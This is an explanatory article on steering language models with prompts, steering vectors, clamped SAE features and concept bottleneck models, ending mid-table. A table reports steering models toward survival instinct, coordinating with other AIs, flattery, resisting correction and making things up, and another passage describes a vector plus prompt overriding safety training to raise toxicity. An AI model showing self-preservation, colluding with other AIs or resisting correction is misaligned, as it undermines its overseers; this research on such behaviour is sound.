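# Steering language models through semantic controls, and how this compares with intervening on concepts

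## Concepts, activations and two kinds of control

Steering a language model means changing its behaviour at the time of use, without retraining it. Someone who wants more formal replies from a chatbot can ask for them in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. They can also alter the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Some developers build models with an internal variable, such as "formality", that a person can set by hand. All three are semantic controls, which are adjustable inputs meant to change one quality of a model's behaviour that is meaningful to people.

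The two kinds of control act at different points in the computation, though, and it is far from obvious that they are equivalent. Comparing them requires some knowledge of how a model turns a prompt into a reply.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of numbers long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Since an activation is a list of numbers, one can also think of it as a point, or an arrow, in a space with thousands of dimensions.

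In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer reads the current activation and adds to it. Engineers call this running total the residual stream, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the input layer to the output layer. Layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, but never from later ones. The paper gives the example of the word "bar" in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model computes the same activation at "bar" in both sentences, because the words that settle its meaning come later.

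After the last layer come the scores. For each token $y$ in its vocabulary the model has a further learned list of numbers, $w_y$, and it multiplies this entry by entry with the final activation $h$ and adds up the products:

$$\ell_y = h \cdot w_y.$$

The score $\ell_y$ is the logit of $y$. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}.$$

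The program picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Suppose now that someone adds a fixed list of numbers $v$ to $h$ at the last layer. Every logit $\ell_y$ moves by $v \cdot w_y$, whatever $h$ was. The probabilities do not move by a fixed amount, and this is why much of the research on steering measures effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of something divided by the probability of its absence:

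$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 50% is a log-odds of 0. A probability of 90% is $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and 99% is $\ln 99$, about 4.6; 10% and 1% are the negatives of these. If the model can choose only between "Yes" and "No", the log-odds of "Yes" is its logit minus the logit of "No", because the sum under the fraction cancels. A fixed change in this difference therefore changes the log-odds by the same amount everywhere, but it may change the probability by forty percentage points in one place and less than one in another. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses log-odds for its steering experiments because, near 0% and 100%, effects are more likely to add up on this scale than on the probability scale.

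A change at a middle layer passes through all the layers above it, which contain non-linear steps, so its effect on the logits depends on the rest of the text. Yet Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments tend to find steering most effective at middle layers (the 15th of 28 in one broad investigation), while the mathematical theory covers only the last layer. Explaining this mismatch is an open problem.

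### Concepts as directions

A concept here is a quality or category that people can name and judge, such as past tense, formality or the colour of a bird's wing. Some concepts have two values, some have several, and some come in degrees. Most activation steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that moving an activation in that direction makes the model treat the text as having more of the quality.

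The idea comes from work on single words. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) did arithmetic on the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a small language model had learned for each word. The model was trained on 320 million words of broadcast news and was given no information about grammar. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a point very close to "queen", and the difference between "apple" and "apples" was roughly the difference between "car" and "cars". To test this, they wrote 8,000 grammatical analogies of the form "see is to saw as return is to what?", computed $x_{\text{saw}} - x_{\text{see}} + x_{\text{return}}$, and looked for the word whose vector pointed most nearly the same way. The best version answered almost 40% correctly, while guessing gets a small fraction of one per cent.

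Later results were less consistent than the famous example suggests. GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies but, as Lee and colleagues recount, below 30% on a larger one.

In its modern form, which Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022, the linear representation hypothesis applies to whole activations, not only words. Under this hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, and each activation lies some distance along each of thousands of directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation would reach far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". There may be more such directions than there are dimensions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are almost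 at right angles to each other, and the guess that networks exploit this is called superposition.

The strong version of this claim, that all features are directions, is false. Researchers have found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, so that Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. No single direction can capture a circle. Many examples support the weak version, that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues object that it is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and test data for every claim.

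One case they discuss shows how much the choice of concept matters. Nanda and colleagues studied a model that had learned to predict moves in Othello, and tried to read the state of the board from its activations with a linear formula. The formula was right 62–75% of the time when it classified stones as black or white, but 99% of the time when it classified them as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. The information about the board was there throughout, but the researchers had not at first thought of the description that fit it. Someone looking for "formality" in a chatbot could easily be using a description that fits poorly without knowing it.

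An approximate direction may be sufficient for steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists increasingly strong properties that a linear direction might have and remarks that partly satisfying them is often enough.

### Probes and SAE features

The formula in the Othello work is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. A linear probe for formality has a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and it estimates the log-odds that the text is formal as $w \cdot h + b$. Training it requires examples already labelled as formal or informal.

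A good probe shows that information can be read from the model's activations, but the model may not use that information. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give this as one of their main objections to explaining models after training. To learn whether the model uses the information, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

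The direction used to read a concept from a model's activations is also not the same thing as the direction used to write it, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* by changing how activations are represented without changing what the model does. Suppose we double the first number in every activation and adjust the later layers so that the model behaves exactly as before. A vector added to the activations now needs its first entry doubled to have the same effect, while a probe needs its first weight halved to give the same reading. "The formality direction" is therefore ambiguous until we say whether it is for reading or for adding, and using a probe's weights as a steering vector requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles and lengths in the space.

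Sparse autoencoders, SAEs for short, contain a direction of each kind for every feature. An SAE is a small two-part network that learns to break an activation $x$ into components, few of which are active at a time. The encoder computes the activity of each feature, $z_i$, by a weighted sum, and sets it to zero if it comes out negative (some versions require it to pass a threshold). The decoder rebuilds the activation from these activities:

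$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises the error $x - \hat{x}$ and also the amount of feature activity, which pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, which leaves up to a third outside any feature.

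An SAE learns its features without a predefined list of concepts. Researchers name each feature afterwards by inspecting the texts on which it is active, so Jørgensen and Hansen think of an SAE as a large set of unlabelled probes. One of Sonnet's features was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Another was active on many kinds of error in computer code.

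Clamping a feature means holding it at a chosen value, whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues do it in these steps, at every token:

1. Encode the activation $x$, rebuild it as $\hat{x}$, and keep the error $x - \hat{x}$.
2. Replace the activity $z_f$ of the chosen feature by a value $\alpha$, and leave the other features alone.
3. Decode again, add the error back, and pass the result to the next layer.

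When the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the highest value they had seen it take naturally, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting the code-error feature to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, the model gave the output a faulty program would have produced without the fault. Values within the natural range typically had no interesting effect. The researchers suspect this is because a feature normally activates along with several related ones, and they were changing it alone. At a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

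### Pushing and setting

In the formal reply example, suppose that without any control the model has a 1% chance of answering a friend's text message formally, 50% for a customer's question and 90% for a solicitor's letter. One kind of control pushes the model towards formality by adding some amount to the log-odds, so the resulting probability still depends on the starting one. The other kind sets a variable named "formality" to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation follow, so the result no longer depends on the starting probability.

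| Formality without control | After a push of +2.2 log-odds | Formality variable after setting it to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

In these idealised numbers, a push strong enough for the friend's message is far too strong for the solicitor's letter. Setting avoids this problem, but its last column describes a variable inside the model, and a reader may still not find the reply formal.

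Prompts and steering vectors both push a model toward or away from a concept, even when the prompt is worded as an order, such as "You must always answer formally". A steering vector is a direction added to the model's activations, multiplied by a number called its strength. For formality, the vector is usually the average activation on formal text minus the average on informal text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats examples in a prompt as evidence for a concept, and a steering vector as a shift in the model's starting belief in it. In this account, both are terms in one sum of log-odds, which any further text can increase or decrease.

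Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts from the input and then compute the output from those concepts. A person can therefore set the value of a concept such as "formality" by overwriting the model's prediction before it computes the output.

Clamped SAE features lie between. The procedure looks like setting, and Mueller and colleagues even write it in the notation that statisticians use for fixing a variable by intervention, $\text{do}(z_f = \alpha \cdot \max z_f)$. Because the decoder only adds things up, however, the three steps above boil down to

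$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f,$$

which is a push along $d_f$ whose size allows for how much of the feature was there already. If $\alpha$ is the feature's natural maximum, the push ranges from nothing to one full maximum, depending on the text, and that is real setting. If $\alpha$ is ten times the maximum, it ranges from nine to ten, and the allowance hardly matters. The strengths at which clamping does something interesting are thus the ones at which it most resembles adding a constant vector. Many researchers skip the allowance altogether: the formula for steering in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is plain addition, $h + \alpha d_f$. Wu and colleagues tried a variant in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, that clamps a feature only when its value is below the target, and found no significant difference in steering performance, as one would expect if the target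 is nearly always above the natural value.

Clamping one SAE feature also leaves other ways for a concept to affect the output. Mueller and colleagues generally needed about ten SAE features to read a concept as well as possible. If we clamp one feature for formality, the others still vary with the text. The error term, which the procedure adds back unchanged, varies too. In a pure bottleneck model, by contrast, the output depends only on the concept variables.

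Whichever way a control for formality works, anyone relying on it needs to know whether readers find the replies more formal and whether the replies also get longer, colder or less accurate. They also need to know whether it still works beside other controls, such as when the same user asks for concision. In the ideal case, the linear hypothesis would rule out both side effects and interference between controls. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that if unrelated concepts lie at right angles, moving along one has no effect on the others. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, even randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular, so finding right angles is weak evidence that two controls are separate. A control can also combine predictably with others and still have side effects. In the experiments of Mueller and colleagues, steering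 a feature raised the log-odds of its own concept and disturbed several unrelated ones, yet the effects of steering two features together were almost exactly the sum of their effects alone.

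## Prompts and steering vectors as ways of making a concept more likely

A steering vector for formality starts from two piles of text, one formal and one informal. The usual recipe, the difference-in-means method, has five steps:

1. Collect texts that have the quality and matching texts that lack it, as similar as possible in every other respect.
2. Run the model on each text and record the activation at one chosen layer and token.
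3. Average the activations in each pile. Call the averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$.
4. Subtract them to get the vector, $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$.
5. While the model answers a new prompt, replace the activation $h$ at the chosen layer by $h + \alpha v$.

A positive strength $\alpha$ pushes the reply towards formality and a negative one pushes it away. Every activation also reflects the topic, the grammar and the chat format, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of examples have in common. Accidental differences between the sets remain, so if the formal examples also happen to be longer, the vector will push towards longer replies as well.

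*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) made each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate". A vector made from one pair can pick up incidental differences between the prompts, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The two texts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter that followed it. They read the activation at that letter. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

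More recently, researchers have let the model write the examples. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses 20 questions and ten system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), five asking for the behaviour and five for a contrasting one. The model replies five times to each combination of question and prompt, which gives 500 replies for each behaviour before a filter removes the unsuitable ones. A vector made this way partly reflects the prompts' effect on the model.

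### Layer, position and strength

The recipe leaves open several choices that greatly affect how well steering works. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only the source text and the tokens at which they read the activations. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on targets such as mentioning cats or using many emojis, and counted a reply as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. One source for the emoji vector was an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, with activations read at the last token before the answer. Another was an answer full of emojis, with activations averaged over all its tokens. Vectors from the first kind of source succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the second kind.

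Their explanation is that the last token before an answer reflects what the model is about to do, while later tokens mostly reflect what it has already done. A test with antonyms supports this. Activations read after "big", just before the model produced "small", steered far better than activations averaged over a text that already contained "small". The researchers then subtracted the activation for the same question and opening words without the instruction, to remove more of the shared content. For one model, this raised success from 60% to 86%. All these figures are the best found over many layers and steering strengths, so a user who must choose the settings in advance should expect lower success rates.

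Researchers choose the layer for a steering vector by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version and layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Bigelow and colleagues chose layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 20 for Gemma-2-9B, and saw no clear effect at most other layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer 40 of its model because this leaves half the network to process the change.

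Researchers also add the vector in different places. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the user's prompt, *From Behavior to Mechanism* at every token, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) only at the last token of the prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* rescales the vector to length one before adding it, whereas *Steering Awareness* keeps the length the subtraction produced. Steering strengths therefore can't be compared directly across papers.

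In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied how the effects of steering change with its strength. They proved their results for a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens, then tested them on eleven real models. As the strength grows, the probability of the target concept should follow an S-shaped curve. The model's predictions of ordinary text should get worse with the square of the strength near zero, so doubling a small strength does about four times the damage. A perfectly trained model already makes the best predictions it can, and any push moves it away from them. Both patterns mostly held in the real models, though punctuation displaced the concept at some layers and strengths.

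At very large strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt. Transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before computing the scores, so once $\alpha v$ is much larger than everything else, only its direction affects the rescaled activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which this sort of collapse begins, then searching below it for the strongest effect that stays within a set loss of quality.

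### Evidence and prior odds

An S-shaped curve in probability is what a straight line in log-odds looks like. Bigelow and colleagues build their account of prompts and vectors on this. They treat the model as if it were weighing a concept $c$, such as "the replies here are formal", against its complement $c'$, which covers everything else. "Belief" in the concept means the probability that the model's behaviour gives it, and Bayes' rule says how that probability should respond to a prompt $x$:

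$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c)\,p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}.$$

The same rule holds for $c'$. Dividing one equation by the other removes $p(x)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds of formality, before the model reads anything. The second is the evidence from the prompt, which is positive if the prompt is more likely when the concept applies than when it doesn't.

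Suppose the prompt consists of $N$ examples, each a question with a formal answer. If every example were equally informative, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Earlier studies had found diminishing returns that follow a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues let the $n$-th example contribute $A n^{-\delta}$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Adding up these contributions gives approximately

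$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A n^{-\delta} \approx \frac{A}{1-\delta}\,N^{1-\delta} = \gamma N^{1-\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence.

The account of steering vectors relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If a linear probe can read the log-odds of the concept from the activation as $w \cdot h + k$, then adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the reading to $w \cdot h + k + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$. The product $a = w \cdot v$ is the same for every prompt, so the vector acts like a change to the model's prior. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the reading direction $w$ and the adding direction $v$ are roughly parallel, but the argument doesn't really need this, because a different angle between them only changes the size of $a$.

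Putting the pieces together gives the formula they fit to real models (they write $m$ for the strength and $\alpha$ for the exponent $\delta$):

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}.$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds with no examples and no vector. Calling the vector's term a "prior" is partly a choice of words, since a fixed piece of evidence would enter the sum in the same way. One can test whether the contributions of the vector and the examples add, that is, whether the vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount for any number of examples.

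A hypothetical model has log-odds of −4 for answering a friend's message formally, which is a probability of about 2%. A prompt with formal examples adds 3 to the log-odds, and so does a steering vector. Either one alone brings the log-odds to −1, a probability of 27%, which is a gain of 25 percentage points. Together they bring the log-odds to +2, a probability of 88%, which is higher than the 52% that adding the two gains would give. The table shows the effects of the same two controls from other starting points.

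| Starting log-odds | Neither | Prompt (+3) | Vector (+3) | Both (+6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 12% |
| −4 | 2% | 27% | 27% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 95% | 99.8% |

The controls have the same effect on the log-odds in every row. In terms of probability, they seem to reinforce each other in the first two rows and to be nearly redundant in the third. The probability changes suddenly because the S-shaped curve that relates it to log-odds is steepest at 50%.

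The formula also gives the number of examples at which the concept becomes more likely than not. Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for $N$ gives

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b - a\alpha}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)}.$$

If $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$ in the invented case, the model needs 16 formal examples to reach 50% without the vector and one with it.

### How well the sum fits

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used sets of a thousand yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" Each set describes a persona who answers "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always agreeing. The prompt contained 0 to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers. For each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, the researchers averaged the probability of the persona's answer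 over 100 randomly drawn prompts. They then fitted the formula's four constants to the results at most of the strengths and predicted the behaviour at the rest.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over five personas that the model seldom adopts unprompted, such as one that subscribes to moral nihilism. The correlations were 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. But once the model has adopted a persona, the probability stays near 100% whatever one adds, so any S-shaped curve that rises in the right place will correlate well with the data. Predicting the crossover point $N^*$ is harder, and the correlations for it were 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

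The fit was looser for harmless personas that are easy for a chatbot to adopt, such as an interest in science or music, with a correlation of 0.87. The probability starts high for these personas, which leaves less variation to predict and may fully explain the looser fit. Most of the tests used models of about 8 billion parameters, but the correlation was again 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to pick up a persona. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

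Log-odds changed linearly with steering strength only within a limited range, which was −1.5 to 1.5 for the moral-nihilism personas and up to 3 for some others. Beyond that range, the answers drifted to 50%, which is chance, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits individual prompts.

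Those experiments used examples as prompts, but most people steer a chatbot with instructions. Data from Panickssery and colleagues allow a rough check of whether the effects of instructions and steering vectors add in log-odds. They combined system prompts with steering vectors in Llama 2 13B Chat, on 50 two-choice questions for each of seven behaviours, and recorded the average probability of the answer showing the behaviour. If the effects add, the separate effects of the instruction and the vector should predict their combined effect.

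| Behaviour | Neither | Instruction | Vector | Both: sum predicts | Both: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 22% | 34% | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| Accepting correction | 57% | 79% | 83% | 93% | 93% |
| Survival instinct | 35% | 52% | 63% | 77% | 78% |
| Flattery | 63% | 67% | 60% | 64% | 63% |
| Preferring early rewards | 49% | 81% | 66% | 90% | 94% |
| Making things up | 54% | 52% | 78% | 77% | 87% |
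| Refusing | 78% | 95% | 86% | 97% | 92% |

Four of the seven predictions are within about a point, even though the data were not collected for this purpose. The flattery vector failed on its own, so that row was easy to predict. For refusal, the combination did worse than the instruction alone.

The sum is much less accurate when the two controls oppose each other. With the instruction in place and the vector subtracted, it predicts 78% for preferring early rewards, but the measured value was 48%. For accepting correction it predicts 70% against a measured 54%, and for survival instinct 44% against a measured 29%. In each case the vector cancelled most or all of the instruction's effect. Part of the gap may come from averaging, because the 50 questions start from different log-odds and the log-odds of an average is not the average of the log-odds. But a vector working against an instruction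 may also do more than subtract a constant from the log-odds.

### Where prompts and vectors differ

A formula with a single log-odds for one concept against "everything else" also leaves out what happens to related concepts. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and, after each sentence, rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. The six ratings were interdependent and followed paths through a space with few dimensions. Steering towards happiness shifted the whole path, so the ratings for other emotions changed too.

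*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) restates the Bayesian result for prompts of any kind. In this version, the evidence from a prompt depends on the input that accompanies it, while a steering vector contributes its strength times a constant. For example, an instruction to be formal may provide strong evidence before a question about etiquette and very little before an arithmetic problem, but the vector's contribution would be the same in both cases.

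The difference between prompts and steering vectors is even clearer in the model's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took replies that a model had written under a steering instruction and ran them through the model with and without that instruction. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to measure the instruction's effect at each token. The effect was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same change at every token. They then trained a small add-on that uses each activation to estimate how strongly to steer at that token, and it beat constant vectors on three benchmarks.

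Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied which mathematical operations can turn a model's activations under one instruction into its activations under another, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" (*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*). In six models, they fitted increasingly flexible operations on some texts or images, then applied them at one layer to new ones. Adding a constant vector was enough to make the answers more like those to the second question. But nearly reproducing how the second instruction arranged the texts relative to each other took an affine map, which adds a constant and also lets each number in the new activation depend on every number in the old one. Their instructions ask for different tasks, which is a bigger change than asking for a more formal version of the same reply, so a constant vector may come closer to reproducing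 the effect of a request for formality.

This is consistent with the sum of log-odds, because many different changes to an activation can raise the log-odds of "Yes" by 3. A prompt and a vector can therefore have the same effect on the probability of one concept and still produce replies that differ in other ways.

### Prompts and vectors in summaries

Yes-or-no questions can't show such differences. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) studied free text by having thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarize chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They made difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity from small sets of contrasting texts, with 100 pairs for most of these qualities. For comparison, they added a phrase to the prompt, such as "using simple and easy to understand language". They also tried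 the phrase and the vector together.

In the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, steering vectors were generally a stronger control than prompts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of its news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism. The vector alone gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. The two methods were about equally strong in larger models, which follow instructions better.

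Combining a prompt with a steering vector had more effect than using either alone. In Gemma 12B, shifting the average sentiment by half a point took a vector strength of about 1.5 with the vector alone, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. For readability, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters described the American debt crisis of 2013 as "a global economic calamity" when both controls were set for complex language, and as "a big economic problem" when both were set for simple language.

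A lower strength is valuable because strong steering damages the text. Braun and colleagues steered summaries for readability and had another model grade how faithful they were to the source. The grade was 0.93 out of 1 without steering, 0.92 at strength 1, 0.84 at strength 1.5 and 0.69 at strength 2. The damage usually appeared first as invented details that suited the requested tone. For example, an unsteered summary of one news article reported that people had criticised the airline Finnair over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. With the sentiment vector at strength 1.5, the same model wrote that Finnair had won praise for reassuring its passengers. At higher strengths, the summaries became repetitive. Prompts on their own had almost no effect on quality.

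Combining a prompt with the topic vector helps because less of the vector is needed. At a given strength, the combination does at least as much harm to the summaries as the vector alone. In one of the Qwen models, adding a prompt made the summaries less like the human-written ones, especially at strengths above 1.

The toxicity results are the closest parallel to the sudden change in the invented example. The models had been through safety training, and the vector alone had little effect until it was strong enough to wreck the text. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, moderate strengths produced a large rise in toxicity only when the vector was combined with a prompt for toxic text. For sentiment, the advantage of using both controls shrank at high strengths, as expected near the top of an S-shaped curve. These results agree with the Bayesian formula but do not really test it, because Braun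 and colleagues measured scores for tone and wording, not probabilities of a concept, and did not fit the formula.

They also tried leaving out the vector at any token where the activation was already further in the desired direction than the average positive example. This damaged the text less but also weakened the control.

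## Setting a named concept to a chosen value

At any usable strength, a prompt or a steering vector leaves the formality of the reply dependent on where the text started. A concept bottleneck model lets a person fix the value of a concept directly, at least inside the model. Most research on this kind of control uses image classifiers, whose concepts are things like wing colour, so anyone can check a value against the picture. (Language models built on the same plan come in the next section.)

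### From photograph to concepts to species

Early classifiers of this kind were less accurate than ordinary neural networks, which soon replaced them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, closed most of the gap with a simple recipe. They resized one layer of a network so that it had exactly one number per concept, and trained those numbers to match labels that people had supplied. The resulting network has two parts. An encoder $g$ computes a score for each concept from the input $x$, and a predictor $f$ computes the answer from these scores alone:

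$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another distinguished 200 bird species using 112 yes-or-no attributes.

They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept labels and receives the encoder's scores only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the predictor then learns from its scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise the error on the answer plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts. If $\lambda$ is small, the scores can stop matching the concepts they are named after when that improves the answer. The joint model misidentified 20% of the birds, the other two 24%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. On the X-rays, all three bottleneck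 models did at least as well as the ordinary network.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a photograph of a yellow warbler in which the model misses that the bird's primary colour is yellow. With invented numbers, a correction goes like this:

1. The encoder gives "primary colour: yellow" a score of −2. The scores are log-odds, so this is a probability of 12%.
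2. The predictor adds up the scores, with different weights for each species. A rival species comes out ahead of the yellow warbler by 1.
3. A person looks at the photograph and sets the concept to true. The program replaces the −2 with a high score, say 2.
4. The warbler's weight for yellow is 0.5 higher than the rival's, so it gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 and now leads by 1. In a choice between the two species, its probability has gone from 27% to 73%.

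Replacing a score $s$ with a target $t$ changes the result by $w(t - s)$, where $w$ is the concept's weight. Clamping an SAE feature has the same form, since the size of the change depends on the feature's current value. In the bottleneck, however, the photograph affects the answer only through the concept scores, so this concept contributes $wt$ regardless of the score the encoder gave it.

Koh and colleagues tested such corrections using recorded labels in place of the expert. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird models needed several corrections before accuracy rose much, partly because the researchers chose the attributes in random order. The training method also mattered. The independent X-ray model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections but the best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected,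 since its predictor had learned from true values. A joint X-ray model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true values.

### What "true" means as a number

A probability of 100% corresponds to infinite log-odds, so setting an attribute to "true" requires choosing a finite score. Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of that attribute's scores over the training set if the bird has the attribute, and to the 5th percentile if not. They also changed related attributes together, because a person who can see the wing's colour can answer "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing-colour attribute at once.

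Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that the percentile rule can move a score the wrong way. If the 95th percentile is 2 and the model had already given yellow a score of 3, a person who confirms that the bird is yellow lowers the score to 2. The problem is worse for rare attributes. If only 2% of the training birds have an attribute, even the 95th percentile is a score typical of birds without it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that setting a score this way violates Bayes' rule, because the scores that go with "true" form a distribution that also depends on the overall spread of scores.

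One solution is to give the predictor probabilities, so that a true concept has the value 1. When Koh and colleagues did this with the joint bird model, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 20% to 22%. A hard bottleneck passes only zeros and ones to the predictor. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), hard bottlenecks start with lower accuracy and gain little from the first few corrections, but reach high accuracy once most concepts are correct.

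### Leakage

A concept score that can take any value can also carry information about things other than its concept, which is called leakage. Suppose crows usually score 2.1 on "black wings" and grackles 2.6. Both scores mean yes, but the predictor can use the difference to tell the two species apart. Someone who confirms that a bird's wings are black sets its score to the same percentile whether it is a crow or a grackle, which erases the difference.

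Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the usual definitions, which use mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the right answer. Task leakage means that the score reveals more about the answer than the concept does, and inter-concept leakage that it reveals more about some other concept $C_j$:

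$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y), \qquad I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

Leakage is easy to see in one clothing classifier.

 

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave this classifier eight concepts that are too coarse to tell all the garments apart. "Tops", for example, covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A classifier that received the true values of all eight concepts got only 60% of the garments right, yet the bottleneck model scored 91%. The extra 31 points must have come from leakage through the scores. As the researchers corrected more concepts, accuracy fell towards 60%.

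Almudévar and colleagues tested for leakage directly. They excluded some attributes of each image, such as the colour of the floor behind an object, from the concepts. They trained one small network to predict an excluded attribute from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the bottleneck's scores. If adding the scores improves the prediction, they contain information beyond the concepts. The table shows the share of the uncertainty about the excluded attributes that the scores removed.

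| Images | Ordinary network | Bottleneck | Minimal bottleneck | Task accuracy, bottleneck | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in varying positions | 35% | 28% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
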